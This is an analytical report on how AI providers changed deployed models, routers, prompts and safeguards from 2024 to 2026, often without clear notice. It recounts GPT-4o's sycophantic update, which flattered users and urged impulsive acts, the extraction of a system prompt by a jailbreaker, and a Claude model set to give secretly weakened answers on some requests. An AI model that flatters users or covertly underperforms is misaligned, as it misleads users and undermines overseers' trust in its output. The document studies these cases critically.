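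A company offering a yes-or-no service would have to decide what counts as a match when its training set contains only a quotation or a slightly altered copy, and someone with access to the data would have to check that the answers were true. The service would also make suing easier, which is why rights holders want this information and developers have a reason to resist.

In its summary, OpenAI says that it began collecting data in about 2018 and that some of the data may be protected by copyright. A court case has already revealed that OpenAI downloaded books from Library Genesis that year. OpenAI has since deleted those books and could argue that the summary didn't need to mention them. But both statements would still be accurate even if OpenAI had trained every current model on those books.

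## Changes that users discovered in ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 people argued mainly about whether OpenAI had changed GPT-4 itself. Providers have since added more software between the user and the model, such as routers and safety checks. Several of the changes that users noticed from 2024 onward were in that software, and the model name on the screen often stayed the same.

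### Hidden reasoning text

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. ChatGPT showed users only a model-written summary of this reasoning. API customers paid for the reasoning tokens but could not see them. Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he found this frustrating.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that OpenAI would hide its model's raw chain of thought and explained why, so users did not have to discover this themselves. OpenAI wanted to be able to read the chain of thought for warning signs, such as a model planning to manipulate a user. This is useful only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the chain of thought to follow content policies or please users. It also did not want users to see what a chain of thought without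 that training might contain. OpenAI also cited "competitive advantage" and acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages.

Competition is a better explanation than monitoring for why OpenAI hid the reasoning. The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train the reasoning, but OpenAI could have left it untrained and still shown it with a warning. A rival can cheaply gain some of a model's skill by training its own model on the written reasoning, and a summary is less useful for that. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which showed its reasoning in full. The next month OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries for its o3-mini model, but it still didn't show the original text.

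Google's developer website, AI Studio, showed Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning step by step until 2025, when Google replaced it with short summaries. TechIssuesToday reported that developers had used the full text to work out why a prompt was failing.

Reasoning can make up most of a model's output. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer posted the token counts for one Gemini response. The answer took 507 tokens and the reasoning took 1,823, or 78% of the total. Customers who can't see the reasoning have to trust the provider's count of it.

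### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a retrained version under the same name. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

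Users noticed the change in the model's answers. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from their feedback and its own data that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before the rollback and compared it with the one used afterward. Fortune (2025) reported that he had found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt to fix the problem, which it blamed mainly on training, so some of the differences may have been part of the fix rather than the cause.

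OpenAI explained the training fault in some detail. During reinforcement learning, it scores each answer in several ways. A simplified version of the total score is:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one signal, such as whether the answer is correct or safe, and each w is the weight OpenAI gives it. The April version added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal can reward agreement. OpenAI believed that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main signal that was limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders could not test the explanation.

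Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on users' approval, which the new training signal also rewarded.

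Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the behavior clearly violated OpenAI's published rules for its models, which include a section on avoiding sycophancy. Because the rules were public, critics could show that the model was breaking them.

OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", to list their known limitations, and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch. In its promise about announcements, OpenAI didn't mention the software that decides which model answers, and that software caused most of the company's later disputes.

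### Routing in ChatGPT and Codex

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu and let a router choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Users complained about poor answers, and many missed GPT-4o. The next day Sam Altman wrote on X that the router, or "autoswitcher", had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

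Users could see that the answers were bad but could not tell that the router had failed. Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering, adjust how the router selected models, and make it easier to request reasoning manually. Plus subscribers could select GPT-4o again. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had not decided how long to keep offering older models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

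GPT-5's router could also change without a malfunction, because OpenAI continuously trained it on data about when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often the answers were correct. The same question could therefore go to the reasoning model one month and the fast model the next, under the same version name.

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would also begin routing some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some replies sounded different. Some inspected the data ChatGPT sent to their browsers and found the name of another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they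 asked.

OpenAI had announced this policy in advance, but users had to ask to learn that a particular message had gone to a different model. The company had a serious reason for the switch, since a model that handles a crisis badly can do harm. That reason does not explain why OpenAI left the switch unlabeled, because a label naming the model would not have stopped the safer model from answering.

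Similar reports about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, appeared in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the new model as the company's most capable for agentic programming. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted sensitive uses to vetted professionals because it believed the model had crossed a new threshold for cybersecurity risk. A week after the launch, one paying user found that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different, so they turned on detailed logging. They posted a log entry from February 12 in *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. It listed an older model, gpt-5.2-2025-12-11.

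A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, appears to quote the company's explanation that it was rerouting some requests because of cybersecurity checks and planned to add notifications throughout Codex. People could verify their identity to regain access. So the reports of substitution were right, and OpenAI had started rerouting requests before it notified people in the product. We can't tell from the user's log why OpenAI rerouted that request. Some people in the thread complained that the checks were flagging innocent work.

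The log contained the older model's correct name, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was trying to pass one model off as the other. But most Codex users would never have looked there. The forum post also quotes a different rule for API customers: OpenAI could temporarily revoke their access to the model, and their requests would then fail with the error code cyber_policy. An error interrupts the customer's work, but software can detect it, whereas a weaker model may return code that looks fine but contains a mistake.

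### Codex's long conversations

Codex users also complained in 2025 that the agent was getting worse. OpenAI investigated and published its findings in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. One cause was compaction, in which Codex replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that the model has room to continue. Each summary loses some detail, and a second compaction could lose more by summarizing the first summary.

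OpenAI's tests confirmed that Codex performed worse the more compactions a session had. A growing share of sessions used compaction. Users could therefore get worse results on average, even if OpenAI had not changed the weights, because they were giving Codex longer jobs. OpenAI changed the software to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

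This explanation is plausible, and users can test part of it by comparing a fresh session with a long one. Checking how much of the decline came from compaction is harder, because only OpenAI has records of everyone's sessions.

### Grok's system prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people who mention it in posts on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025 users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking, and the company removed it.

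On May 14 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. This time people noticed because the replies were public and strangely similar. xAI said the next day that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic.

xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also said that it would stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts was a larger step than most of its competitors had taken, and it let outsiders see later edits without having to trick the chatbot into revealing them.

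The new measures did not prevent a worse incident in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to software outside the language model. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist. A published prompt helps only if it includes all the instructions the chatbot receives, and people who read it on GitHub cannot check that it does.

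### Gemini's late model card and redirected names

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a model card, the equivalent of a system card. It had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for major new models, and had made related promises to the G7 that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. On April 2, a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming", according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Two days later, Google started charging developers for a preview version, according to its changelog.

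Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April. It denied breaking its commitments and said a fuller report would follow when it released the final version of the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He acknowledged that Google might instead have results but be withholding them until it released the model to everyone. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and it published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

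Then, on May 6, Google released a newer preview and redirected the old name to it. A customer who requested gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 now got gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06. Google recorded the change in its changelog, and near the end of a launch post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) told developers that the old name "now points to" the new version, so they did not need to do anything. But Google gave no advance notice in either place, even though a date in a model's name suggests a fixed version.

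Many developers learned of the change when their software started behaving differently. One spent hours looking for a mistake in his own code before he noticed that the response named the May model. Another, Jack Darcy, was building an app that helps survivors of sexual violence turn their accounts into reports for legal use. Techzine reported that after the update the service blocked this material even when developers had changed the settings to allow it.

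*Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* describes tests that others ran on Vertex AI, Google's service for business customers. They sent the same requests to the March and May models, with randomness set to zero and a fixed seed, and compared the text, token probabilities and token counts. The March and May names gave completely different results, while two names for the March model gave identical ones. The differences alone would prove little, because one model can answer the same request differently even under these settings. The identical results are better evidence, because they are unlikely unless both names led to the same model. Google was apparently serving different models under the same dated name on two of its services.

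The evidence that the May model was worse is weaker. One developer pointed to a public test of recall in long stories, on which the March model had scored 90% with 120,000 tokens of text and the May model did much worse. Others in the thread reported slower answers and more invented facts, but one thought the new model followed instructions better. Google replied in the thread after eight days that it would take the feedback into account, but it did not promise to keep dated versions fixed.

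For anyone relying on a snapshot, the redirection matters more than the late card. Without the card, customers knew less about the model's risks, but they could still test the model and keep using the version they had tested. The redirection made their tests out of date without changing the name in their code. A research score published for "03-25" after May 6 may actually belong to the May model, and a reader can't tell unless the researcher recorded the model named in each response.

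Google can reasonably say that redirection keeps software running when a customer hasn't prepared for a model's retirement. That helps someone with a casual chatbot, who would probably prefer a slightly different answer to none. Redirection is riskier for a company that has checked a model for legal or medical work. If the company got an error message instead, it would at least know it needed to test a replacement.

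Google has continued to redirect old model names to newer models, though it sometimes gives more notice. In June 2025 it told developers that it would redirect the May preview to the finished gemini-2.5-pro on June 26. In February 2026 it gave 11 days' notice that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then pointed that name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on March 9.

In the best-documented case from the second half of 2026, Google replaced finished models rather than previews. On October 8 it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which was eight weeks old, to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. Google announced this in its changelog the same day. The changelog has no earlier warning for either model, although Google may have told customers by email. Google's guide to model names recommends that most finished products use a specific stable model, because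 these "usually don't change", and gives gemini-3.5-flash as its example.

Google did give customers more than three months to test a replacement for gemini-2.0-flash, announcing on February 18, 2026 that it would shut the model down on June 1.

### The Llama 4 version that topped the rankings

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta noted in its announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but it released a different version for download.

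Researchers who tried both the experimental and downloadable versions of Llama 4 noticed that the experimental one wrote much longer answers and used far more emojis. LMArena published examples of the votes and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. LMArena then changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

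Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. LMArena allowed some companies to test several variants and publish only the score they preferred. The site converts votes into scores in such a way that model A should beat model B with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

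Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because random error has usually raised the winning score. With 27 equal variants, the highest score is on average about two standard deviations too high. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, that adds about 10 points, which raises the expected share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.4%.

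That could move a model several places in a crowded ranking, but luck on this scale would not explain a fall from second to 32nd. Tuning the experimental version to win votes probably mattered much more. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and argued that testing before release helps developers learn what people like. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but the gap between the two versions of Maverick had already appeared in LMArena's own rankings.

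### Which part changed, and whether anyone meant to mislead

| Case | What changed or differed | How people learned of it | Apparent intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 | Reasoning text returned to users | Announcement at launch | Deliberate, partly commercial |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Weights | Note at launch, then comparison with the download | Deliberate; Meta disclosed it poorly |
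| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Its answers, with sparse release notes | Deliberate update, accidental flattery |
| Gemini previews, May 2025 | Model behind a dated name | Same-day notice, response data | Deliberate |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Its public replies | Deliberate, but unauthorized according to xAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Router | Poor answers, then Altman's post | Accidental |
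| Sensitive chats, September 2025 | Router | General notice, then browser data | Deliberate safeguard |
| Codex, 2025 | Harness | Complaints, then an investigation | Accidental |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Router | Slower answers and a user's log | Deliberate safeguard |
| Gemini Flash, October 2026 | Model behind a stable name | Same-day notice | Deliberate |

The Llama 4 case comes closest to deception, because Meta used one model's score to promote another. But Meta did mention the experimental version in its announcement, and outsiders don't know whether the company expected readers to miss the difference. In Grok's case, someone at xAI evidently meant to influence the answers, but the public has only the company's word that this person acted alone.

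None of these cases is evidence for the common suspicion among users that companies secretly give them a cheaper model to save money. GPT-5's router could save OpenAI money by choosing the fast model more often, but OpenAI had announced that the router would choose which model to use.

A dated snapshot would have protected customers from the GPT-4o update, but not from a new router or system prompt. Google's redirections show that a provider can also make a snapshot's name point to a different model. In the Gemini preview and GPT-5.3-Codex cases, the response data gave the correct model name, so software that compared it with the name in the request would have caught the switch at once. The same check would not reveal an edited system prompt or a retrained model served under its old name.

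## Claude in 2025 and 2026: faults, changed settings and a hidden limit

Three times in less than a year, Anthropic had to explain why Claude was giving some people worse answers than they expected. Faults in the company's servers caused the problem in August and September 2025. A series of changes to Claude Code, one of which contained a bug, caused it in March and April 2026. In June 2026, Anthropic set its newest model to give weaker answers to certain requests and decided not to tell the users making those requests. The model's name stayed the same each time, and users could not have told from a poor answer which kind of cause was behind it.

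### Server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and each type needs its own software. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), an article on the software news site InfoQ, reports that developers saw this as a large part of the company's difficulty. A fault can affect Claude on one type of chip but not the others.

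Users began complaining in August. On September 9, Anthropic confirmed in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, that it had found two bugs. The first had affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for about a month, starting on August 5, before Anthropic fixed it. On September 17, the company published a longer account that described three bugs.

The first was a routing error. Some short requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On Google's Vertex AI, it affected fewer than 4 requests in a million between August 27 and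 September 16. Someone using Claude through Google could therefore see no problem while people using Anthropic's own service were getting bad answers.

The second bug put odd characters or broken code into some answers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported.

The third was in the sampling software, which usually narrows the choice of next token to the likeliest few before drawing one at random. On Google's chips, Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the likeliest tokens. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Claude could then write the wrong word even when its weights had scored the tokens correctly. A workaround that Anthropic had added for a different problem the previous December had been accidentally hiding this bug.

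Anthropic normally checked its service with benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements. Engineers also tried new versions themselves, and the company released them to a small group first. These checks were poorly suited to catching the third bug, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result also depended on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

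A benchmark average also hides rare failures. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a fault ruins 1% of its answers at random, its score falls only to 79.2%, which is easy to mistake for chance. But many users will notice the fault. The chance that a user gets at least one ruined answer in n requests, when each has a probability p of failing, is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 100, this is 63%, assuming failures are independent. So a company can see almost no change in its tests while most of its regular users have a real example to complain about.

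Anthropic caught another fault sooner. It reported that an update to the software that runs its models had made some Claude Opus 4.1 answers worse for 56.5 hours, from August 25 to 28, and that it had reversed the update. Willison (2025) recorded this because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was giving worse answers at busy times to save computing power. The company's postmortem denied this: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't check the company's intentions, but the faults are fairly consistent with the denial. They included odd characters in people's answers, which would be an unlikely result of a discreet attempt to save money. Anthropic also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, although this made its service slightly less efficient.

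But users who saw a connection between load and quality were partly right. A change to load balancing made the routing error much worse, and the token bug was in a method that Anthropic had chosen for its speed. Efforts to run the service efficiently had made some answers worse, even if nobody at the company had decided to accept that.

One reader of the postmortem inferred from the routing error that servers configured for very long texts must do worse on short ones, and guessed that these servers used some form of compression. If the inference is right, Anthropic's server configuration can affect the quality of a model's answers even when everything is working as intended.

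### Complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints was about Claude Code, which reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Users said that it had become less intelligent and more forgetful, and that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis on GitHub of 6,852 session files, which record what Claude Code did during a piece of work. InfoQ (2026) reported that the files contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower.

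This was better evidence than most complaints because it recorded what the tool had done rather than what people remembered. The shift matters because code is easy to break if you edit it before reading the parts that depend on it. But session files come from real work, which changes from week to week, so Claude might have behaved differently because the later tasks were different. The files also couldn't show what Anthropic had changed.

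A benchmark post was less convincing. It claimed that Claude's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, but critics objected that the two runs had used different tasks, which could account for the whole drop. If half of the tasks in the second run were new and harder, and Claude scored 53.3% on those and still scored 83.3% on the rest, its overall score would be 68.3% without any change in the model. A fair comparison would use only the tasks that appeared in both runs, and even then, chance could affect the scores a lot if there were few tasks.

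Anthropic at first denied that it had made Claude worse. It had started looking into the reports in early March, but it had trouble separating them from the usual mix of praise and complaints, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems. On April 23 it published a postmortem that traced them to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
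| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits and lower token use | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Faster restarts | A bug kept clearing it, so Claude became forgetful |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter answers | A 3% drop on one test |

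At least one of the three was in effect on 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20. They affected different users at different times, so the decline looked widespread but inconsistent.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks but was much faster. A message inside the program explained the change, and users could switch back. After the complaints started, Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. The company then restored high effort as the default and set an even higher level for the newer Opus 4.7.

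The caching bug was a mistake in a change that should have done little harm. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can see why it made an edit or ran a command. Anthropic also stores the processed form of the conversation in a cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new message. The cached copy expires after a long enough pause. Anthropic therefore decided that when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, it would delete the old reasoning a single time to leave less text to reprocess.

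The bug made Claude Code delete the old reasoning at every later turn too, so each request kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of an action, it could lose even the reasoning behind that action. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had started. The deletions also left the conversation no longer matching the stored copy, so Anthropic's servers had to process more of it from scratch. The company believes this is why some users reached their limits too quickly.

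The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Many employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and even when they tested the public version, an unrelated experiment hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

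Anthropic had tested the word limits for several weeks without seeing any decline. It found the 3% drop only after the complaints, when it ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each.

### What the users had right and wrong

Users were right that Claude Code had become worse, and many had described the symptoms accurately. Laurenzo found that Claude reasoned less, as one would expect after Anthropic lowered the default effort, and people who called it forgetful were describing the caching bug. InfoQ noted that the postmortem does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms matched closely.

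The faults were in the harness, so anyone who thought Anthropic had weakened the model itself was wrong. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. According to Anthropic, the API was unaffected, so a developer who sent the same questions directly to Opus 4.6 should have found nothing wrong. If the result in the benchmark post came from the API, none of the three changes could explain it.

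This also explains how the company could deny the problem in good faith. It could quickly confirm that the model and the servers running it were working normally, but customers were complaining about the product, which had changed. OpenAI's December 2023 statement about "lazy" GPT-4 had the same weakness, because it covered only the model.

The suspicion that Anthropic was cutting costs is harder to judge. Anthropic explained its decisions by citing users' waiting times and usage limits. But subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so Anthropic also saves money when Claude reasons or writes less, and it didn't say in the postmortem whether those savings influenced its decisions. The caching bug doesn't fit the suspicion, because it made Claude use more computing power.

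Anthropic announced one of the changes, the lower effort, in a message inside the program, although Fortune later described the changes as quiet. The postmortem mentions no such notice for the other two. A user who dismissed the message in March and then spent weeks wondering why Claude seemed worse would probably not have felt informed, but would have had less to complain about than a user who was never told.

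Anthropic promised to have more of its employees use the public version, to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits and thanked the people who had sent specific examples. It had already promised to improve its internal processes after the 2025 faults. Those faults were in the software that runs the model, while the new ones were mostly in the product built on top of it, so better tests of the underlying software would not necessarily have caught the new faults.

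### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but extra safeguards; Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted partners. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The same applied to attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

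The system card also described a restriction on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on the systems that prepare and run a model's training or on the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by modifying the prompt or the model. Anthropic wrote in the card that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Willison (2026) reproduced the passage the next day.

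Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on a research team in one of those organizations could therefore have been much larger than the average across all customers. If the affected organizations made up 0.1% of the total and used Claude about as much as the average customer, roughly 30% of their traffic would be affected (0.03% divided by 0.1%). The share would be higher if there were fewer of them, and lower if they used Claude more than average, as AI developers probably do.

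#### Anthropic's reasons

In the card, the company said it set the limit because it was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without equivalent safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the people most willing to break the rules would ignore the ban, so it also wanted a technical barrier.

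Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in posts on X that Willison (2026) quoted. People can test a visible safeguard repeatedly until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could target fewer requests, which let the company release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake).

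Visible safeguards involve a tradeoff, because someone who sees a refusal learns roughly where the boundary is and can reword the request. The same is true in cybersecurity and biology, where the potential harm is more immediate, yet Anthropic had chosen visible safeguards for those areas and accepted more false positives.

Secrecy also makes false positives worse for the people they affect. A biologist who sees that Opus 4.8 has answered a harmless question can complain, rephrase it or use another model. Under the hidden limit, a student whose harmless training code was caught would get bad help and might blame the idea or Fable 5. Anthropic could not have learned about such mistakes from complaints, so its claim of very few false positives depended on its own measurements.

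#### The critics' case

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the objections began within hours and came from people who disagree about much else. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made the fullest case in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its model and called the visible safeguards consistent, if frustrating. But he objected to a model that became less intelligent without notice, calling it "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier and a weaker model for AI research, as it had for biology.

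Lambert's main practical complaint was that he could no longer trust Fable 5 in his own field. The problem extended far beyond 0.03% of traffic, because a researcher who had read the card and got a disappointing answer about training a model couldn't know whether Anthropic had weakened that answer. This made every answer on the subject doubtful, including the vast majority that Anthropic had left alone.

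Others objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked at Anthropic, feared the policy would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The card doesn't support that fear very well, since it describes a narrow limit on building frontier language models. But outsiders couldn't check how narrow the limit was, because they couldn't see when it applied.

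Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to want others to build frontier models with Claude, even if some of those reasons were commercial. But he called the secrecy a serious mistake.

That distinction seems right. A company can refuse to help its competitors, and most customers would understand a message saying so. But the hidden limit let people believe they were getting Fable 5's full capability when Anthropic had deliberately given them less.

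### The reversal and the edited system card

Anthropic backed down within about two days. It apologized and told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said that, starting that week, flagged requests about frontier AI development would go to Opus 4.8 with a visible notice, as those about cybersecurity and biology already did. API customers would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic warned Fortune that users might see more false positives while it improved the new classifiers.

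The quick change suggests that a visible version had been possible all along, though it meant blocking more harmless requests. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Lambert added a note to his article crediting the company for acting quickly, but said that this did not fully repair the broken trust.

Anthropic also edited the system card on June 11 and added a changelog to the front. The log says that an earlier version of the card had described the initial version of these safeguards, and that the company had since changed both the safeguards and the descriptions. It lists edits in three places:

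- The section on new safeguards now describes a fallback to an Opus model.
- In the assessment of alignment risk, Anthropic removed a footnote about models running under the old safeguards, and the word "further", because these safeguards no longer differed in kind from the others.
- The section on model welfare, which considers whether Claude might have experiences that matter morally, now says that its concerns apply to the earlier version.

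This is better than changing the card without a note, and the log links to a company post on X. But Anthropic didn't disclose in either the log or the rewritten section on safeguards that the old limit had been invisible to users, and it removed the 0.03% estimate from that section. Someone who opens the card today would learn that Anthropic replaced a safeguard, but have to look elsewhere to understand why people had been angry. The original wording survives mainly because Willison, Lambert and others copied it.

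The card still has a passage on model welfare, which says that the initial safeguards changed Claude's capabilities while it was running and that early prototypes made its reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic fixed this before the launch. It had also interviewed its own models about the safeguards, and Mythos 5 raised several concerns. So the company had thought carefully about how the limit might affect the model, but it planned for users not to notice the limit.

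### Was the limit disclosed?

Arguably, Anthropic did disclose the limit. On the day of the launch, it published a 319-page card that described the practice, its purpose and its estimated reach. The section on new safeguards is on pages 13 and 14, and readers found the passage within hours, though critics said it was buried. A company that wanted to deceive its customers would have said nothing, and outsiders might never have detected a limit that affected 3 requests in 10,000.

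Publishing the policy also gave up part of the benefit of secrecy. Only the exact boundary stayed hidden, so a competing laboratory that read the card would know not to rely on Fable 5 for this kind of work.

On the other side of the argument, most people never read a system card, and the launch announcement could easily have misled those who read only that. In a passage Lambert quotes, it lists the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promises that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". A reader could reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 would always tell users when a safeguard had been applied. The announcement was accurate about the safeguards it listed, but the exception was in a different document.

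General notice works when people can use it to protect themselves. People who see a notice that a shop records its customers on video know that it applies to them and can decide whether to go in. Even a Fable 5 customer who had read every page would have known only that Anthropic would deliberately weaken some answers on a loosely defined subject, and Anthropic had designed the system to keep customers from finding out which.

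The second argument is stronger. The card is a good defense against the charge that Anthropic concealed its policy, and it makes the episode very different from a secret substitution. But it doesn't resolve the complaint that a user would ask for help, get a deliberately weakened answer and mistake it for a normal one. Anthropic came to much the same view, and said in its apology that users should be able to see which safeguards it has in place, and why.

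### What visible fallback has been like since June

Visible safeguards can also lower a model's performance, and Anthropic published some figures on this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, a safeguard interrupted Fable 5 in 20.9% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished the work. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. If the interrupted attempts had matched Opus 4.8's average and the rest had matched Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. The actual score may be lower because the interrupted tasks were harder than most for Opus 4.8, or because changing models partway through hurt performance.

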